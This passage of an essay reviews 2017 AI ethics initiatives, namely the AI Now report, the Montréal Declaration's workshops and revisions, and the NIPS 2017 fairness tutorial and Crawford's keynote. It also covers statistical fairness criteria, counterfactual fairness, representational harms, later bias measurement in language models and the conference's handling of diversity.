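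The other six recommendations were broader. Campolo and colleagues asked for more research on AI in hiring and workplace monitoring, for bias research that goes beyond technical fixes, and for strong standards for auditing AI systems in use. They wanted companies, universities and conferences to publish figures on the participation of women and minorities. They also wanted the industry to hire experts from outside computer science and give them decision-making power, and they wanted codes of ethics to come with oversight and accountability.

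The AI Now report said little about long-term AI risk. It described its subject as AI's near-term effects and listed "disagreement about the risks of AI" as an obstacle to holding companies accountable, without taking a side in that disagreement. In the press release, Whittaker regretted the "tendency to focus on the distant future" when institutions were already using untested systems. Her argument was about where attention should go, and it doesn't show that the distant risks are small. Testing and monitoring would be useful against both kinds of risk.

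### Fifteen workshops about the year 2025

The Université de Montréal held a forum on the socially responsible development of AI on 2 and 3 November 2017. Travers (2017) reports in *Montreal Forum Tackles Ethics in AI* that about 400 people took part and that the forum ended with the release of a draft declaration. A group of experts had built the draft around seven values, each with a one-sentence principle: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility.

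The university then held 15 workshops over three months in early 2018. More than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders attended, according to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. Many of the workshops took place in public libraries. The university's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* also lists a museum, a session at Haïti House and an undergraduate course on ethics and security.

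Each workshop opened with an introduction to AI and its ethical problems. Groups of five to eight people, each with a facilitator, then discussed a scenario set in 2025 about education, health, justice, work or the "smart city". A concrete case gave people without technical training something to argue about. The groups then turned their worries into recommendations for Quebec. The table's last column gives the clause in the final declaration closest to each discussion.

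| Scenario | Worry | Proposal | Closest clause in the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classroom AI detects children with learning disabilities | The profile could follow a child through school | Digital literacy training for staff, students and parents | AI must not lock people into a profile, especially in education |
| A smart fridge and watches send a couple's health data to their insurer | Burgers and fries could raise the premium | Overhaul the Consumer Protection Act | Nobody may use AI to impose a lifestyle through surveillance or incentives |
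| A robot cares for a woman with dementia and lets her family check everything | She might not want her family to know it all | Support open-source algorithms | Society should support shared algorithms and open data |

The match is close, but it doesn't prove that the workshops produced these clauses, because the organisers wrote both the scenarios and the draft. The table also shows how much of the workshops' detail the declaration left out. One group wanted to change a particular law, but the nearest clause in the declaration is a general rule about lifestyles. The university published the workshops' recommendations separately.

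More sessions followed in the autumn, with union members, arts organisations and a group in Paris. Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) announced the final text on 4 December 2018 and invited everyone to sign it. (Mila is Quebec's AI research institute.)

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The final text, the Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, has ten principles, each divided into four to ten specific clauses. The principles of solidarity, diversity, prudence and sustainable development are new. Justice became equity, and most of the material on knowledge moved into the principle of autonomy.

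The draft's principle of responsibility gave AI developers a duty to work against the risks of their innovations. In the final text, the principle mostly prevents people from shifting responsibility to a machine. Only humans can be responsible for decisions that follow an AI's recommendation, and only humans may decide to kill. The duty to anticipate harm moved to the principle of prudence. But another new clause says it is "not reasonable to place blame" on developers or users when a reliable system causes harm while working as intended. Together, these clauses leave nobody to blame for some harms. That may be morally right, since accidents happen, but an injured person would still need compensation, which the clause doesn't mention.

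The principle on autonomy also changed. In the draft, developers were supposed both to promote human autonomy and to "control, in a responsible way, the autonomy of computer systems". The final principle covers only human autonomy, and adds clauses against propaganda, attention-capturing techniques, and imitations of human features that could make people mistake an AI for a person. These clauses are still relevant now that so many people talk to chatbots. What remains of the demand to control autonomous systems is mainly a clause that people must always be able to verify that AI is doing what its makers programmed it to do. That is hard to apply to a neural network, since nobody writes its behaviour line by line.

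### Who took part

The workshop participants were volunteers, so they were probably more interested in AI than their neighbours. The figure of 500 also combines citizens with experts and stakeholders, so it doesn't show how many ordinary citizens took part. A random sample would have been a better basis for claiming to represent Quebec.

The organisers could reply that a deliberation is meant to find good reasons and overlooked problems, which does not require a representative sample. That is a fair defence of the workshops as a source of ideas, but a weaker one of the "strong democratic legitimacy" that the Université de Montréal wanted for the recommendations, particularly as experts had chosen the seven values before any workshop met.

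AI Now consulted fewer kinds of people. Campolo and colleagues wanted members of affected communities at the centre of decisions about AI, yet they based their own recommendations on research and a workshop of experts. Working with civil liberties groups only partly made up for this. But the experts' demands were easier to check, because anyone can find out whether a company has published its trial results, while few people would agree on whether a product has strengthened solidarity.

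### Whether principles bind anyone

Two weeks before Montreal released its draft, Campolo and colleagues made the main objection to documents of this kind. Codes of ethics from engineering bodies and research institutes relied on companies adopting them voluntarily. Nobody tracked whether companies followed the codes or had a way to connect following them with better results, so a company could sign one as marketing.

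Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a member of the declaration's scientific team, answered this in The Conversation in December 2018. He saw the principles as a basis for new rules and laws, and thought governments would have to force businesses to use methods that reduce discrimination. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the drafting, described the same order to a Canadian parliamentary committee, with principles first, then standards, regulation and legislation, according to openparliament.ca.

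This reply works better for some clauses than for others. A legislator could copy the rule that people should know when an AI made a decision about them. But another clause allows AI to cause "ill-being" if it leads to greater well-being than people could otherwise attain, and a company could defend almost any product that way. AI Now's recommendations were more specific, but they weren't binding either, so an agency or company could ignore them without penalty.

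Governments have since turned some of these ideas into rules. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment, test a system for bias before using it and monitor the results. That is close to what AI Now wanted from public agencies. Since September 2023, Quebec has required organisations to tell people when a decision about them was fully automated and, on request, to give the main factors behind it. The declaration has similar clauses, but so does the European Union's data protection law, which predates the final declaration, so the declaration's influence on Quebec's rule is hard to establish. A broader Canadian bill on AI died in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025 gave federal agencies a year to introduce testing, impact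 assessments and monitoring for high-impact AI, but it does not cover the state and county courts that use scores like COMPAS.

### Critics employed by technology companies

Both projects relied on people with ties to the companies they were judging. Crawford and Whittaker kept their posts at Microsoft and Google, and the declaration's scientific team included Joëlle Pineau, who ran Facebook's AI lab in Montreal.

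The texts contain real criticism of those companies. Campolo and colleagues wrote that Google had failed to stop unequal display of job advertisements to men and women, and they cited a partnership between Google's sister company DeepMind and Britain's National Health Service as a privacy failure. The Montreal declaration opposes attention-capturing design, monopolies, and services that make people give up control of their data, all of which would be awkward for Facebook. The ties might still have softened the demands. AI Now told public agencies to stop using certain systems, but asked companies only to test and monitor theirs. That difference could also be because governments owe people due process and companies usually don't, and the documents alone don't show which explanation is right.

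Whittaker's case is better evidence. She helped organise a walkout of Google employees in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment. In April 2019 she wrote that Google had told her to give up her work on AI ethics and at AI Now if she wanted to stay. Google denied retaliating against her, and she left in July 2019. An employee could publish criticism of Google in 2017, but it would be unwise to assume that a company will always tolerate such criticism.

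### Later work

AI Now shifted its focus from bias towards the power of AI companies. In 2018 it published a detailed proposal for impact assessments in public agencies, and in 2019 it called for a ban on using emotion recognition in important decisions. Whittaker became president of the messaging service Signal in 2022, and Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West took over the institute's leadership. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, argues that a few companies have gained too much control over AI and over the public debate about it.

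Montreal's consultation method spread more widely than the declaration's text. In 2020 Dilhac's research group and Mila ran online deliberations for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which was preparing its own recommendation on the ethics of AI. Member states adopted the recommendation in November 2021, but like the declaration it isn't legally binding. The declaration's website has the text in ten languages and still invites signatures, but the activity report there covers only 2018 to 2022. Bengio has since turned to the long-term risks that neither project dealt with at length. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of research first published in full in January 2025, and that June he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI systems.

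## The fairness tutorial and Crawford's keynote at NIPS 2017

AI Now and the Montreal organisers wrote mainly for governments and companies. Engineers heard about fairness at NIPS, which drew nearly 8,000 researchers to Long Beach, California, from 4 to 9 December 2017, according to WIRED's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*. (Gizmodo Australia wrongly placed it in Spain, where the 2016 conference had taken place.)

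On the first day, Barocas and Hardt (2017) approached fairness through statistics, causality and measurement in their *NIPS 2017 Tutorial on Fairness in Machine Learning*. They wanted to give the audience tools for examining particular cases, and did not try to settle what fairness is within a single technical framework. A later textbook, *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, covers much of the same material in detail.

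### Three statistical criteria

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria. Barocas and colleagues reduce them to three, which use only a person's group (A), score (R) and true outcome (Y). Two quantities are independent, written ⊥, if knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. They are conditionally independent given a third quantity if this holds among people with the same value of that quantity.

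The COMPAS figures below come from *Intro to Fairness + Bias in Classification* (Aameri and Allin, 2020), a set of teaching slides based on Hardt's course and the tutorial. The figures count only the label "high risk", not medium.

| Criterion | Statement | Measures it corresponds to | COMPAS, black and white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | R ⊥ A | Statistical parity | 28% and 11% were high risk |
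| Separation | R ⊥ A given Y | Error rate balance | Of those who did not reoffend, 16% and 5% were high risk |
| Sufficiency | Y ⊥ A given R | Calibration, predictive parity | Of those at high risk, about 70% of each group reoffended |

Sufficiency is slightly weaker than calibration. A COMPAS score of 7 is not a probability, so it can't be calibrated in the strict sense, but people who score 7 can still reoffend at the same rate in both groups. If this holds for every score, replacing each score with the share of people at that score who reoffend makes the scores calibrated.

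The impossibility theorems concern separation and sufficiency, but independence and separation also conflict when base rates differ. Suppose a score flags a share *a* of the people with the property and a share *b* of those without it, and these shares are the same in every group, as separation requires. It then flags 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* of a group with a base rate of 50%, and 0.4*a* + 0.6*b* of a group with a base rate of 40%. Independence requires these totals to be equal, which happens only if *a* = *b*, when the score is useless because it flags people with the property no more often than people without it.

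Each criterion has a weakness. An employer can satisfy independence by hiring 10% of each group, choosing carefully in one and at random in the other. The second group will then perform worse at work and get a bad reputation. This hiring would violate separation, but enforcing separation can make predictions worse for some groups than they need to be. Sufficiency is easy to meet because ordinary training tends to produce it, as long as the data reveal which group people belong to. Northpointe's main defence of COMPAS, that it satisfied sufficiency, was therefore weak evidence that the score was fair.

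### Two stories behind the same data

All three criteria depend only on the data, which do not show why groups differ. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) constructs two situations that look identical in the data but seem to call for different verdicts.

In a lending example of their construction, the two groups of applicants are coded as +1 and −1, and an applicant with score r repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2r)).

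In the first story, repayment rates differ between the groups, and the lender also sees each applicant's financial record, x. Among people who repay, x is unrelated to group, and the same is true among people who don't. The most accurate score is x plus the group code, so a lender who uses it is profiling people by group. Two applicants from different groups with the same record of 0.5 score 1.5 and −0.5, which gives them repayment chances of 95% and 27%.

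In the second story, the score is the applicant's wealth. One group is richer on average, but repayment depends on wealth alone. The lender never looks at anyone's group, yet applicants with wealth of 1.5 and −0.5 again have repayment chances of 95% and 27%.

Group, score and outcome have the same joint distribution in both stories, so any test that uses only these three must give the same result for both lenders. Both fail separation, and subtracting the group code from the score fixes both. For the first lender, that leaves the financial record, which seems right. For the second, it takes a point from every member of the richer group and gives one to every member of the poorer group, so equally wealthy applicants from different groups get different scores. You might defend that as a remedy for an unjust wealth gap, but you would have to base the defence on how the gap arose.

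### Counterfactual fairness

One response is to put the causal story into the definition of fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, a paper at the same conference, call a prediction fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Write Ŷ for the prediction, X for the person's other observed features and U for background factors that nobody observes. For every prediction y and every other group a′, they require:

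P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The calculation first estimates the person's background factors from what is known about them, then changes their group in the causal model and works out what the model would predict. Changing the group also changes everything that depends on it, such as where the person lives or went to school. A simple way to satisfy the definition is to use only information that group membership does not affect.

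Their example of car insurance shows why deleting race from the data may not help. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. An insurer that knows a driver's race can allow for the difference in taste and get a better estimate of aggression, which makes its prediction fairer.

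Kusner and colleagues also predicted first-year grades for 21,790 US law students. In one fair version, they removed the parts of students' earlier grades and entrance scores that race and sex predicted, and used the rest. In the other, they estimated a hidden variable called "knowledge". The typical error was 0.873 with all the data and 0.894 without race and sex. The two fair versions had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, about 5% to 6% higher than with all the data.

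The main difficulty is that someone has to supply the causal model, and data can't fully test it. The law school model assumes that knowledge does not depend on race or sex. If worse schools have left some students knowing less, that assumption is false, but no one can tell from the grades whether knowledge is unequal or grading is biased. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of causal equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable would not generally settle which is right. One reviewer, in the reviews published by NIPS (2017), warned that the conclusions would not be robust if the assumptions failed, and asked for experiments on what happens when they do.

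They also argue that their definition makes the impossibility theorems irrelevant, because the target becomes a version of the outcome that race does not affect. But changing the target doesn't remove the original conflict, since a lender still loses money on actual defaults.

Rosenblatt and Witter argued in 2023 that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity, also called statistical parity. Ricardo Silva, who helped invent the definition, rejected this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). The two coincide in simple models, where predictions based on factors unrelated to race are the same on average for every group. But statistical parity, unlike counterfactual fairness, allows an employer to favour half of a group and wrong the other half, provided the totals match.

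### What the target variable measures

The tutorial's third perspective, measurement, concerns what the data stand for. A model learns to predict an outcome, called the target variable, but the outcome an institution cares about is often hard to record. Courts therefore use arrests in place of crimes. A hospital might use painkiller prescriptions in place of patients' pain, and then the model learns any bias in how doctors prescribe.

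Even "default" on a loan is less definite than it sounds. In the US credit data that Barocas and colleagues analyse, the recorded outcome includes being at least 90 days late on any account, so someone who paid a small bill three months late counts the same as someone who never repaid a mortgage.

The best-known case appeared in 2019, when Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. At a given score, black and white patients cost about the same, so the score looked fair by the standard of calibration. But the health system spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, so black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Selecting by health instead would have raised the share of black patients among those chosen from about 18%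 to 47%.

No fairness criterion that used cost as the outcome, Y, would reveal this. Separation and sufficiency are both defined with Y as the true outcome, so a badly chosen Y undermines both. Barocas and colleagues suggest that if people can't agree on an adequate target, it may be right to stop using a predictive model for that decision.

### Crawford's two kinds of harm

Kate Crawford of AI Now gave her keynote, "The Trouble with Bias", on 5 December. According to Packt Hub, she began by tracing the word "bias" from an oblique line in the fourteenth century to undue prejudice in the sixteenth and a systematic difference between a sample and a population in the twentieth. In machine learning, the word often means the error of a model that is too simple for its data, while in law it means judging by preconceptions instead of evidence. A system with no bias in the machine learning sense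 can therefore still be biased in the legal sense. For the talk, she defined bias as a skew that produces a type of harm.

She then distinguished two types of harm. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly gives or withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a mortgage. A representational harm occurs when a system reinforces the subordination of a group, whether or not it withholds anything. Crawford had developed the distinction with Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach in a 2017 paper, *The Problem With Bias*. On a keynote slide reproduced in *Bias I*, she described allocative harms as immediate and easy to quantify, and representational harms as long-term and difficult to formalise.

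One kind of harm can lead to the other. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias [Corrected]* reports Crawford's example, a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, which found that searches for names common among black Americans tended to bring up ads for criminal background checks. An employer who saw these ads might reject the applicant, but Crawford argued that associating black people with crime does harm even when no job is at stake.

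She listed five types of representational harm:

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | The system repeats an assumption about a group | Google Translate turned gender-neutral Turkish sentences into "She is a nurse" and "He is a doctor" |
| Recognition | The system fails to see people properly | Nikon's camera software judged Asian people to be blinking |
| Denigration | The system produces insulting labels or text | Google's search box completed "jews should" with "be wiped out" |
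| Under-representation | A group is missing or nearly missing | An image search for CEOs showed one woman, at the very bottom |
| Ex-nomination | The dominant group counts as normal and goes unnamed | A tagging system that writes "female doctor" for women and "doctor" for men would do this |

The last example is an illustration and does not come from Crawford. Packt Hub mislabels all five types as allocative harms, and Abel (2017), in *NIPS 2017 Notes*, makes a similar mistake. Bender (2024) lists most of the same types but adds quality of service, as when speech recognition works better for some groups than others.

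Crawford asked engineers to practice "fairness forensics", her term for pre-release tests and dataset records like those the AI Now report had recommended. She also asked them to work with experts from other fields and to think harder about the ethics of classification.

The third request went furthest, because one possible answer was that engineers should not build a system at all. Her examples included the Wang–Kosinski face study and the Trump administration's plan for software to screen people at the border. Domino's *On Ingesting Kate Crawford's "The Trouble with Bias"* reports that she also spoke about René Carmille, who ran the punch-card census in wartime France. He sabotaged it so that the authorities could not use it to find Jews, whom more accurate classification would have put in greater danger.

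### Whether engineers can fix representational harm

Crawford thought technical fixes were necessary but not enough to address representational harm. Some later evidence supports her. After Google Photos labelled black people as gorillas in 2015, Google blocked the label. This stopped the insult but did not make the system better at recognising people, and the app could no longer find actual gorillas.

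Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on the words that appear near them, are another example. At NIPS 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues presented a way to remove gender stereotypes from them, so that "nurse" would be no closer to "she" than to "he". In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg showed that the stereotypes remained in the altered embeddings. Words such as "nurse" and "receptionist" were still close to each other, and a classifier could tell stereotypically male words from stereotypically female ones about 89% of the time.

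Fixing a biased system also requires choosing a standard. Kay, Matuszek and Munson found in 2015 that women made up 11% of the people in image results for "CEO", though 27% of American CEOs were women. An engineer could aim for 27%, which would accurately reflect an unequal world, or for 50%, which would overstate women's actual share. Crawford asked "whose idea of neutrality is at work", a question that engineering can't answer.

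Her broader theory is less convincing. According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), she argued that biases causing representational harm are at the root of all allocative harm. But different base rates are enough to give a score unequal error rates, even if neither group is stereotyped. Stereotypes could plausibly contribute to different arrest rates by affecting policing, but that doesn't show that every allocative harm starts this way. A medical model, for example, may fail a small group simply because it has too few examples from that group.

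Some forms of representational harm can be measured, which qualifies the claim that it is hard to formalise. The CEO study measured under-representation two years before the keynote, and researchers now routinely measure stereotypes in language models. One common test, BBQ, includes questions such as which of two people is bad with technology, when the only information given is that one is old and the other young. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 answered over 99% of these ambiguous questions correctly.

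A model can do well on such a test and still follow stereotypes. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a list of words and asked them to match each one with a name, such as Julia or Ben. The models, even those that appear unbiased when asked directly, followed stereotypes of race, gender, religion and health. In another of their tests, GPT-4 was more likely to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and people with white-sounding names for supervisory jobs. This connects the two types of harm, since a representational bias would affect who gets the better job. The 2026 experiment with faces edited to "look gay" similarly measured stereotyping in pictures.

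Practitioners still find these tests difficult to use. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), including Chouldechova and Wallach, interviewed 12 people who measure representational harms in language models as part of their work. The interviewees often could not use the published tests, sometimes because the tests did not measure what they needed to know. Wallach and others argued the same year that evaluators should borrow from the social sciences and carefully define a concept such as stereotyping before building a test for it. The tutorial had made a similar point about target variables.

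So Crawford was too pessimistic about measurement but mostly right about fixes. Even better tests of models won't capture the harm she described, because they measure what a model writes and the harm is to how people see each other. Measuring that harm requires studying the people who read the output.

### The conference's own conduct

About 90% of authors at NIPS 2017 were men, according to Abel's notes on the opening statistics. Black in AI, which Timnit Gebru and Rediet Abebe had founded that year, held its first workshop there on 8 December. Gebru had counted six black people among the thousands at the 2016 conference. Some participants could not get US visas, and one tried to present by video from Ethiopia but had no working sound.

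Attendees also complained about sexist jokes and the lack of childcare at a conference whose sponsors could afford lavish parties. Intel hired the rapper Flo Rida for one of them. At the closing party, a member of a band of academics joked on stage about sexual misconduct.

The following week, the statistician Kristian Lum published an account of sexual harassment by two senior men in her field. Most of what she described happened at statistics conferences, but she also criticised the joke at NIPS. Lum belonged to the research community that the tutorial and keynote had just presented to the wider field. She had co-written the Oakland study of PredPol and had given a guest lecture on recidivism prediction in Hardt's course that September.

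In 2018 the NIPS board appointed diversity and inclusion chairs, strengthened the code of conduct and arranged support for childcare. The board took longer to change the conference's acronym. "Nips" is slang for nipples and an ethnic slur against Japanese people, and attendees had made sexual jokes about it for years. The board surveyed past participants, found no clear consensus and announced in October that it would keep the name. After a petition and further protests, it changed the acronym to NeurIPS in November.
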